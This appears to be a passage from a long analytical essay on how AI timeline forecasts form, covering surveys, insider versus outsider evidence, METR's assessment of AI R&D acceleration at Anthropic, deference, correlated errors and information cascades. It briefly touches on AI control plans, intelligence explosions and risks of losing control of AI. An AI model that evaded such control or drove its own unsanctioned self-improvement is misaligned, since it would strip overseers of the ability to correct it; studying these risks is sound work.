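A group's average opinion can change because its members changed their minds or because its membership changed. Grace and colleagues had to consider this when their survey's timeline moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, because they had also added four venues. Authors from the two original venues gave almost the same timeline as the others, so the added venues can't explain the shift. Even so, the surveys compared two sets of respondents rather than the same people at two times.

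Following the same people over time is more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. To measure a community's influence, researchers would also need to follow similar people who didn't join, since everyone's timelines may shorten when a strong new model comes out. Suppose people expect AGI in 2040 before joining a community and in 2034 two years later, while those who stay outside move from 2050 to 2047. The initial ten-year gap is selection. Joiners then moved by six years and outsiders by three, so about three years of the joiners' change looks like influence. The true effect could be less, because people whose timelines were already shortening might have been more likely to join. Researchers would also have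 to keep questioning people who left, or they would repeat the mistake in the example of the company whose worried staff resigned.

A simpler method is to compare newcomers with long-standing members. If people have short timelines in their first week, their new colleagues can't have persuaded them, although a blog or podcast from the same community might have. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in timelines between people who had spent more or less time in their field, but they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people. They also found that 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The veterans may have become less worried with experience, or the more worried ones may have left. The veterans also entered the field when it attracted different people.

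The best evidence would come from randomizing exposure. If an AI safety fellowship had 200 suitable applicants and 100 places, its organisers could choose fellows by lottery and ask all 200 applicants for their forecasts before the draw and a year later. The two groups would be similar on average, so a lasting difference between them would be the fellowship's effect. The comparison would have to include fellows who dropped out and rejected applicants who found another way into the field, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.

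## Closed communities and private evidence

Choosing fellows by lottery could show how an AI safety fellowship changes their forecasts, but the same experiment would be harder to interpret at a large AI company. New employees there join colleagues who expect rapid progress, and on the same day they may get access to private evidence, which only some people can see, such as internal data or a model that the public won't see for months. If their timelines then shorten, either their colleagues or the evidence could be the cause. When people inside AI companies agree, outsiders have to judge how much of the agreement comes from private evidence and how much from working and socialising together.

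### Offices, parties and The Curve

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, states that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Their employees therefore know things about current AI capabilities that outsiders can only guess.

But employees also agree about things they can't learn from an unreleased model. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who attends San Francisco's AI parties and conferences, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 about her long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all had no idea, and most feared that few jobs would be left. Sun described a "quiet consensus" in the industry that AI would displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. A researcher may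 have watched an unreleased model do an accountant's work, and she may know from her company's sales data which firms are buying it, but she can't learn from either how many accountants those firms will dismiss.

Sun also found researchers excited about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She says it polls very badly with Americans, most of whom want jobs, and that the researchers don't realise this because their communities are insular. They can't justify this mistake by pointing to private evidence, because polls are public.

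Living in San Francisco may also affect expectations about AI. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026), by *Fortune*'s technology editor, describes life there among driverless cars, fighting robots and billboards that urge employers to "stop hiring humans". Residents see some real evidence of what the technology can do that people elsewhere lack, such as a driverless car steering safely around a cyclist, but the billboards are only advertising.

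Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", attended The Curve in October 2026 for the second year running. The conference, one of the scene's main gatherings, brings a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists to Berkeley. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes it as warm and chatty, but with "a strong, dark current of fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath.

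One panel opened with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents write most of an AI company's code early in the year, run most of its experiments by midyear and set its research agenda by the end of the year. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to believe this scenario, and thought it would begin within three to six months unless something changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs CSET, guessed that a limited form of superintelligence might be five to ten years away. Many others there expected it sooner.

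Another panel took as its premise that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. A premise like that lets people discuss what to do about such AI, but it also discourages asking whether the date is right. A doubter in the audience would have had to interrupt or keep quiet, and people nearby might have taken silence for agreement.

Much of the conference ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages candour. A friend at a major AI company told Pariser that the company and a rival had similar plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, and that nobody had a reasonable plan after that. But the rule also makes remarks harder for readers to evaluate. An employee of one AI company compared the moment to December 2019, just before Covid spread around the world, when "some weird thing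 is going on somewhere else". Readers can't find out which company he works for, what he has seen there or how his earlier warnings turned out. He may not have meant that he had seen anything, since his comparison puts him among the people far from the outbreak.

Pariser warns that he saw only a small part of the conference and that his own interests shaped his account.

### Researchers inside and outside the companies

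Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one faster, until the process no longer needs people.

Researchers at the leading American AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with groundbreaking ideas. The company researchers regularly discussed the subject at work and said their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

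Participants explained this divide in different ways. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched progress for years and seen one objection after another fail. Others pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. These explanations could all be true, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes.

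Former employees could help separate the influence of private evidence from that of the employer and colleagues, because they have seen the evidence but have left the company. If the evidence were overwhelming, most of them should still hold the company view. The former employees in this study had mixed opinions, but there were only four. They may also have left because they already disagreed, and the evidence they saw may be out of date.

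Field and colleagues also heard about differences between countries. A professor from China said that users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, which one PhD student contrasted with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". Field and colleagues call this part of their findings speculative. Even if the difference is real, it could come from culture or from access to evidence, since few people in Europe or China can see an American company's internal data. Interviews with staff at the leading Chinese AI companies would be more informative, because those companies have unreleased models of their own.

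Field and colleagues used a small, purposive sample, choosing people for their relevance and trying to include contrasting views. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. Such a sample can show which arguments researchers make, but not how common those arguments are. For example, 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but people who write papers about intelligence explosions are unusually likely to think so.

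Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI for their own use if it can do AI research, and a fifth expected them to release it. If companies do keep it, the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see will grow.

### What an insider's alarm is worth

Outsiders who don't have access to the evidence can still tell that insiders are alarmed. How much they can learn from that alarm depends on how often insiders would be alarmed even without worrying evidence.

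Suppose the claim is that AI has doubled the rate at which a company improves its models. An outsider gives this a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If insiders would be alarmed 90% of the time when the claim was true and 30% of the time when it was false, their alarm is three times as likely if it is true. By Bayes' rule, this likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or a 43% chance

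Now suppose that employees own shares that gain value when their company's technology looks powerful, and that they also pick up alarm from one another. They might then be alarmed 60% of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5:

1/4 × 1.5 = 3/8, or a 27% chance

Disagreements about how far to trust insiders are mostly about that second percentage, the rate of false alarms. Some facts suggest it is fairly low. By October 2026, according to Pariser, more than 1,300 staff and leaders at the top companies had signed the letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development, which could cost them money if it succeeded. Sun reports that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, so people who voice alarm can also lose respect. On the other hand, a company that attracts believers will have alarmed employees whatever its latest model can do, and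 at a gathering like The Curve, voicing calm may take more courage than voicing alarm.

It also matters what evidence an insider's opinion rests on. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thinks that an AI model could train its own successor within a year or two, although perhaps not one of the most advanced models. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he writes that his reasoning comes mainly from public information. If readers examine that information themselves, his position gives them little extra reason to believe him. His private knowledge may still have influenced which public trends he trusts, and he couldn't have published Anthropic's secrets even if they were his best evidence.

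Companies sometimes release some of their private evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up the company's work. But Anthropic chose which data to publish, and readers can't know whether the rest would support the same conclusion. Letting an outside investigator ask for other data is more useful than relying on the company's selection.

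### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough investigation of this kind is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

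METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

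In this case, insiders could see more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one of them, Mythos, was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That argument fails once the unreleased models are plotted too. METR could plot them because it knew when most Anthropic employees had got access to each one.

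Anthropic had also been more reassuring in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who routinely discounts company statements as hype would have been even further off here, because the public statement was, if anything, too modest.

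The public still can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow it down. Readers therefore still rely on testimony, although it now comes from METR instead of employees.

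METR is a better source in some ways. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models for the work. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, so its members weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But one member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict then reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. It works in the same small Bay Area community as many of the people it was assessing, so it may share their assumptions despite its financial independence.

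Access didn't remove all doubt either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to conclude from it. METR never tried the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable.

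A second group of outsiders, the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, is now asking to see the evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the full assessment in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This would let the committee test METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors, although the committee would need technical help.

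### How far the assessment should change an outsider's mind

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly. He argues that people with private information "were already shouting from the rooftops", so anyone who needed METR to tell them had made a mistake earlier.

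His criticism is fair to people who had given the alarm no weight. But one confirmed alarm shows only that insiders were alarmed when there was something to see. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often they are alarmed when there is nothing to see, and METR's assessment doesn't cover that. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while much of the alarm was about superintelligence and losing control of AI.

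Someone who has already taken the alarm into account should not count it twice. Suppose METR's finding is nine times as likely if the claim of doubled progress is true as if it is false. An outsider who starts at 20% should then move to 69%. Starting from the 43% reached after the alarm would give 87%, which is too high if the alarm came from the same data METR examined. In that case, METR's finding should replace the alarm. The alarm would still add something if employees also knew things that METR didn't.

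METR examined only one company, and insiders at different companies have different information. Engineers at Anthropic and Google haven't seen each other's internal data, so they may know a great deal about their own company but little more than an outsider about the other.

Comparing companies could help estimate the rate of false alarms. An investigator with METR's level of access to several companies could measure how much progress had sped up at each one and ask staff how much they thought it had. If staff reported a doubling as often where progress was steady as where it had doubled, their reports would be very weak evidence of a doubling. The investigator should ask staff about their own company, because news from Anthropic could reasonably alarm staff elsewhere.

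### When first-hand experience misleads

Employees can form an opinion about acceleration without seeing secret graphs, because they can feel how fast they are working. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times. She thinks this fits METR's finding surprisingly well.

A company's models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, and AI speeds up only the work. If work and experiments matter about equally, the work has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten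 times.

The match with 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR wouldn't have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The same steps would then give a speed-up in researchers' work of anywhere from about 2 to 25, even before the adjustment for harder ideas, so a very wide range of self-reports would have seemed to fit.

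People can also be badly wrong about their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

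These programmers had plenty of first-hand experience. But they couldn't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so each of them had to compare how the work went with a guess about how it would have gone otherwise.

The trial's results are now dated, since it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but both results were consistent with no speed-up. Early in 2026, METR decided that the data were unreliable because some programmers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The second trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR concluded that the true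 speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and larger than it had been a year before.

Self-reports avoid that problem, because respondents don't have to give up AI, but they bring back the earlier one. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It judged the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and wording, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Even an accurate answer about speed can exaggerate the benefit. An engineer who asks AI for ten charts she would never have drawn by hand has made charts much faster, but her work may be hardly more valuable.

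Outsiders can also rely too much on the 2025 trial. In *wunan's shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one commenter dismissed a report that Anthropic's heaviest users of AI typically felt twice as productive, citing METR's finding that people overestimate such effects. The trial is a good reason to doubt self-reported numbers, but it gives little reason to believe that AI still slows programmers down. It also has little bearing on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which draws on test scores rather than self-reports.

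## Borrowed opinions counted as independent ones

Few people can spend eleven weeks inside an AI company, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, so most people who state an AI timeline have borrowed at least part of it. Deferring to someone means moving your opinion towards theirs because you trust their judgement, without working through their reasons. This is often sensible. A linguist who tests how well models translate Swahili has no time to forecast chip production, and someone who has spent a year on it will probably forecast it better than she would.

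When many people defer to the same source, they can be misled by counting one another's opinions as separate evidence. Suppose 100 researchers each have a hunch about when AI will reach some milestone, and one published report is exactly as reliable as a single hunch. Let the variance of a hunch, meaning its average squared distance from the truth, be 1. If the report and the hunches err independently, a researcher who takes the midpoint between her hunch and the report halves her variance to 0.5, so all 100 have good reason to do this. But half of every opinion then comes from the report, and averaging the opinions can't remove the report's error. Their average has a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 if everyone had kept to their hunches, which means it is typically five times as far from the truth.

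### The effective number of opinions

The effective number of opinions is the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. To calculate it, take *n* forecasters whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and average out to zero over many questions. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average forecast combines *n* individual variances with *n*(*n* − 1) overlaps between pairs:

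[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *n*² = (σ² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For 100 forecasters with ρ = 0.3, *m* is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Another 900 forecasters would barely change it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
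|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however large the crowd. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for experts who give probabilities. In the real forecasts used by *Partial Information Framework* (2015), methods based on averaging also gained almost nothing from having more than about 30 forecasters.

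A correlation of 0.3 doesn't require slavish copying. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper about groups of AI forecasters, relates the correlation to how much of their evidence they share. If everyone gives a weight of *w* to one shared source and the rest to private evidence that is equally reliable, then

ρ = *w*² ÷ [*w*² + (1 − *w*)²]

A weight of 40% gives a correlation of 0.31, and a weight of two-thirds gives 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, even a huge crowd provides only as much information as 1.25 independent people.

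Forecasters can also lose information by talking to each other before anyone collects their forecasts. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives an example with three experts whose forecasts are 1, 3 and 5, for an average of 3. One expert talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other, and each then reports the average of their own forecast and those they heard. The average of the three reports rises to 3.33 if the best-connected expert started at 5, and falls to 2.67 if that expert started at 1. That expert's forecast counts for 44% of the result instead of a third, even though nobody was biased. Among sparsely connected networks, Fernandes finds the greatest loss of accuracy in those where everyone talks to one central person.

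The effective number of opinions measures how independent they are, not how good they are. A hundred people who copy an excellent report have only one opinion between them, but it may be much better than the average of a hundred careless guesses. Agreement alone also doesn't prove that people's errors are highly correlated, because people who study a question separately and all get it right will agree too.

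### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people copy earlier opinions and stop adding their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even among people who reason perfectly and have no wish to conform. In the paper's model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

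For example, 100 researchers might say, one after another, whether a new training method will work on large models. Each has run a small test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and before the tests the method was as likely to work as not.

Priya goes first and follows her test, so Tom can work out her result from her answer. If his own test disagrees, the evidence is evenly split, and in this version he follows his own test, so Lena can work out his result too. Suppose both say yes. Even if Lena's test points to no, two tests outweigh one, so she says yes. She would have said yes whatever her result, so the next researcher learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as Lena, and so is everyone after him.

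Priya and Tom are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The rest of the time they disagree, their tests cancel out, and Lena is in the position Priya was in. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

If the researchers had shared their test results instead of just their conclusions, the majority of the 100 tests would have pointed to the wrong answer less than one time in 10,000. Once a cascade has started, agreement among nearly 100 researchers provides only as much evidence as two tests, which justifies about 84% confidence, though an outsider who hears them agree may feel certain.

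In the original model, people with evenly split evidence toss a coin, so Tom's answer reveals less about his test and the share of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes how overconfident people can improve everyone else's decisions, because they act on their own evidence when others would toss a coin or copy.

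One slightly better expert can make a group's judgment less accurate. If everyone knows that Priya's test is right 71% of the time and that the other tests are slightly less reliable, Tom should copy her even when his own test disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The group then relies on a single test and is wrong 29% of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones.

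Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one new test that contradicts the crowd, the next researcher's own test can matter again.

The model fits AI timelines only loosely, because a timeline isn't a yes-or-no answer. If Lena could give a probability, she would say 70% if her test result was no and 93% if it was yes, so the next researcher could infer the result. People in laboratory versions of the game also go against the group far more often than the theory predicts. Cascades are more plausible for choices such as whether to leave a PhD for a job in AI safety, where others see the decision but not the doubts behind it. For timelines themselves, partly shared errors are probably the bigger problem.

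### Hearing one source several times

People could avoid being misled by shared sources if they noticed the overlap and allowed for it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people do this by asking students in Bonn to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paying them for accuracy. In one task, four equally reliable computers produced the estimates 12, 9, 10 and 0. Half of the students saw those four numbers, whose average is 7.75.

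The others saw the first computer's number, 12, followed by its average with each of the other three computers' numbers: 10.5, 11 and 6. They could easily recover the original numbers. For example, if the average of 12 and another number is 10.5, the other number must be 9. The researchers had explained how the messages were made, and everyone had to pass a quiz on it before starting. But someone who averages the four messages gets 9.88, because the 12 counts several times.

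The median answer was 8 among students who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping ones. The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to help in this task. It moves people towards the repeated source's answer, which is sometimes right. The overlap changed answers significantly in nine of the ten tasks. In the main experiment, it cost students about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

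Most students either corrected for the overlap almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the payment made them spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 in the main experiment and 0 in a simpler version with two computers and two messages. When they kept the two computers but added more messages, the median rose to 0.25, although the arithmetic was no harder. When students worked with both kinds of messages in turn, which drew attention to the difference, the vast majority answered correctly. Their main difficulty was noticing the problem, since they could do the arithmetic once they noticed it.

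Students with higher test scores made the mistake less often, and AI practitioners may be better at statistics than the average student. But the students had a diagram of who had heard from whom, while someone who reads five posts predicting AGI by 2030 usually doesn't know that three of the writers got the date from the same podcast.

### When seeing other people's answers helps

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* is a well-known warning about shared opinions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for answers close to the truth,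 so they had no financial reason to conform.

Seeing others' answers made the students' estimates much more alike and made the students more confident, but it didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. Someone who consulted such a group afterwards might have mistaken its close agreement for evidence that it was right.

The students themselves had still benefited. For any group,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their answers

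where the spread is the variance of the answers around their average. If the spread shrinks and the error on the left stays the same, the members' own errors must have shrunk too. Looking at the others' answers was good for the typical student, even though it added little to what the group knew.

The result surprised other psychologists. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier research in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested whether the shape of the network matters. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network (everyone had the same number of contacts), a centralized network (one person had far more influence) or a control group. People estimated quantities such as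 the calories in a meal, saw their contacts' answers and could revise their own. Group estimates improved in decentralized networks and tended to get worse in centralized ones.

A group's average can improve in this way if people with better answers revise them less. If a meal has 300 calories and three people guess 300, 500 and 700, their average is 500. If everyone moves halfway to the average, it stays at 500. If the person who guessed 300 keeps that guess while the other two move halfway, the average falls to about 467.

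Centralization alone can't reconcile the two experiments, because nobody in Zurich had a special position in the network. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence also depended on how the first guesses were distributed. If most guesses are moderate but a few are enormous, the few distort a simple average. Giving one randomly chosen person extra influence can then help, because that person probably made a moderate guess. Without such extreme guesses, the average is already good, and giving one person extra influence makes it worse.

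The Zurich students' guesses were very lopsided. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but their average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses. It was 132, much closer to the true figure than the ordinary average, so discussion had much less error to correct. Whether social influence helps depends on who gains influence, how the first guesses are spread and how the researchers combine the answers.

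Estimates of AI timelines are lopsided too, because some people answer in centuries or say never. Survey teams usually report medians, which limit the effect of extreme answers, so a dominant voice has less distortion to correct. The people with the most influence over timelines also aren't a random sample, since they may have earned their audience by being right or attracted it by making striking predictions.

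Sharing results can also affect which evidence people collect. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated scientists choosing what to test and found that in some situations a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results. If everyone hears at once about a run of unlucky results from the better method, they may all abandon it, and nobody collects the data that would have shown it was better. In a less connected community, someone is more likely to keep trying it, but the community takes longer to agree. In later simulations by other researchers, the advantage shrank when the better method was more clearly better or each scientist collected more data. Zollman's result therefore supports keeping several ways of forecasting AI in use, but it is a poor reason for forecasters to hide their results from one another.

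### The reports behind AI timelines

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who state a timeline have formed it independently. Clarke worried that members of the effective altruism community were treating one another's timelines as independent when their knowledge all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten was only an illustrative number, but even ten such people would not be fully independent, because they read one another's work. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to 2.7 independent forecasters.

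In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong took the post's survey about whom they deferred to on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar enough assumptions to count as one cluster. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have exaggerated their independence because having your own view looks impressive. One person who discussed the results admitted that even their supposedly independent views were heavily influenced by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo gave, because "the vibes have trickled down to me".

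Many people deferred to Cotra because of her 2020 report on "biological anchors". The report uses comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It then estimates when someone could afford that much computation. Readers could put their own numbers into her model. One of Clarke's examples of an honest answer is from someone who did this after 30 minutes of reflection and got a median of 2030, but hadn't read enough to know whether they accepted the report's assumptions.

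Twenty people who did the same might get twenty different dates, but they would all have assumed that computing power largely determines when such an AI arrives. If that assumption is wrong, all twenty dates could be wrong in the same direction. A wide range of answers therefore doesn't show that the errors are independent.

People now often draw on two newer sources, METR's time-horizon trend and *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo. METR's trend tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. The original analysis found that this length had doubled about every seven months. *AI 2027* used that trend in its timeline forecast, and Cotra now works at METR. Someone who cites Cotra, METR and *AI 2027* as three reasons to expect rapid progress is therefore counting some of the same evidence and people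 more than once. If METR's tasks are unlike most real work, for example, both the trend and forecasts based on it could mislead in the same way.

A commenter on Clarke's post recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. Most couldn't explain why, except that smart people they trusted had said so. A couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, but all these opinions may have amounted to only one independent opinion.

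Another commenter argued that people can defer without realising it. Someone hears a technical argument that AGI is ten years away, and thinks she is responding to the argument when she is mostly trusting the speaker. Even if she assesses the argument, she may not have heard the counterarguments, because the speaker left them out or didn't know them.

Opinions can also depend on a shared source when people react against it. A third commenter warned of "anti-deference", in which people who dismiss a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus become more confident that timelines are short because he doubts it. If many people react to Marcus this way, their errors become correlated, just as they would if they all followed him.

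Sceptics of rapid progress also often cite the same few sources. The EA Forum critic who thought AGI almost impossible in the next few years cited two of them, the survey of experts who doubted current methods and METR's early-2025 programming trial. Ten sceptical posts that cite the trial all rely on the same study of 16 people, even if their authors have different backgrounds.

### Estimating the correlation

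Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI timelines. We can't estimate it from forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows the errors yet, and one outcome would be too little data anyway.

Researchers can measure how independent forecasts are when the questions already have answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three older AI models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro calculated each model's error on each question by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the model's probability, then measured how closely the models' errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in crowds, but those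 people weren't forecasting AGI.

This method can exaggerate how much forecasters rely on shared sources. Two people who have never met and answer 50% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, because their errors would be identical. Questions with numerical answers, such as the best score on a named test by December, would reduce this problem. Researchers could collect such forecasts from people who also state AGI timelines and calculate the correlation once the answers are known. This might underestimate the correlation for AGI timelines, since people probably borrow more from others when direct evidence is scarce.

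AI models could become a shared source if many forecasters consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear sign that the models had pulled people's forecasts towards their own. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and few people regularly asked chatbots for forecasts at the time.

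Researchers could also estimate how much weight people give to each source. They could ask people directly, although the survey on deference suggests that many wouldn't know or wouldn't admit it. Some forecasters already volunteer this information. In *broad timelines*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and adds that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen that timeline by much.

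It would be more reliable to watch how readers respond when a popular report changes its forecast. If the author moves the expected date by ten years and readers move theirs by four, readers seem to give the report a weight of about 40%. But the news that changed the author's mind may also have changed theirs directly. The best test would be the correction of a calculation error, which would change the report's date without revealing anything new about AI. Anyone who moved their own timeline in response must have been relying on the report, whether or not they had said so.

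## How forecasts of AI progress from different groups turned out

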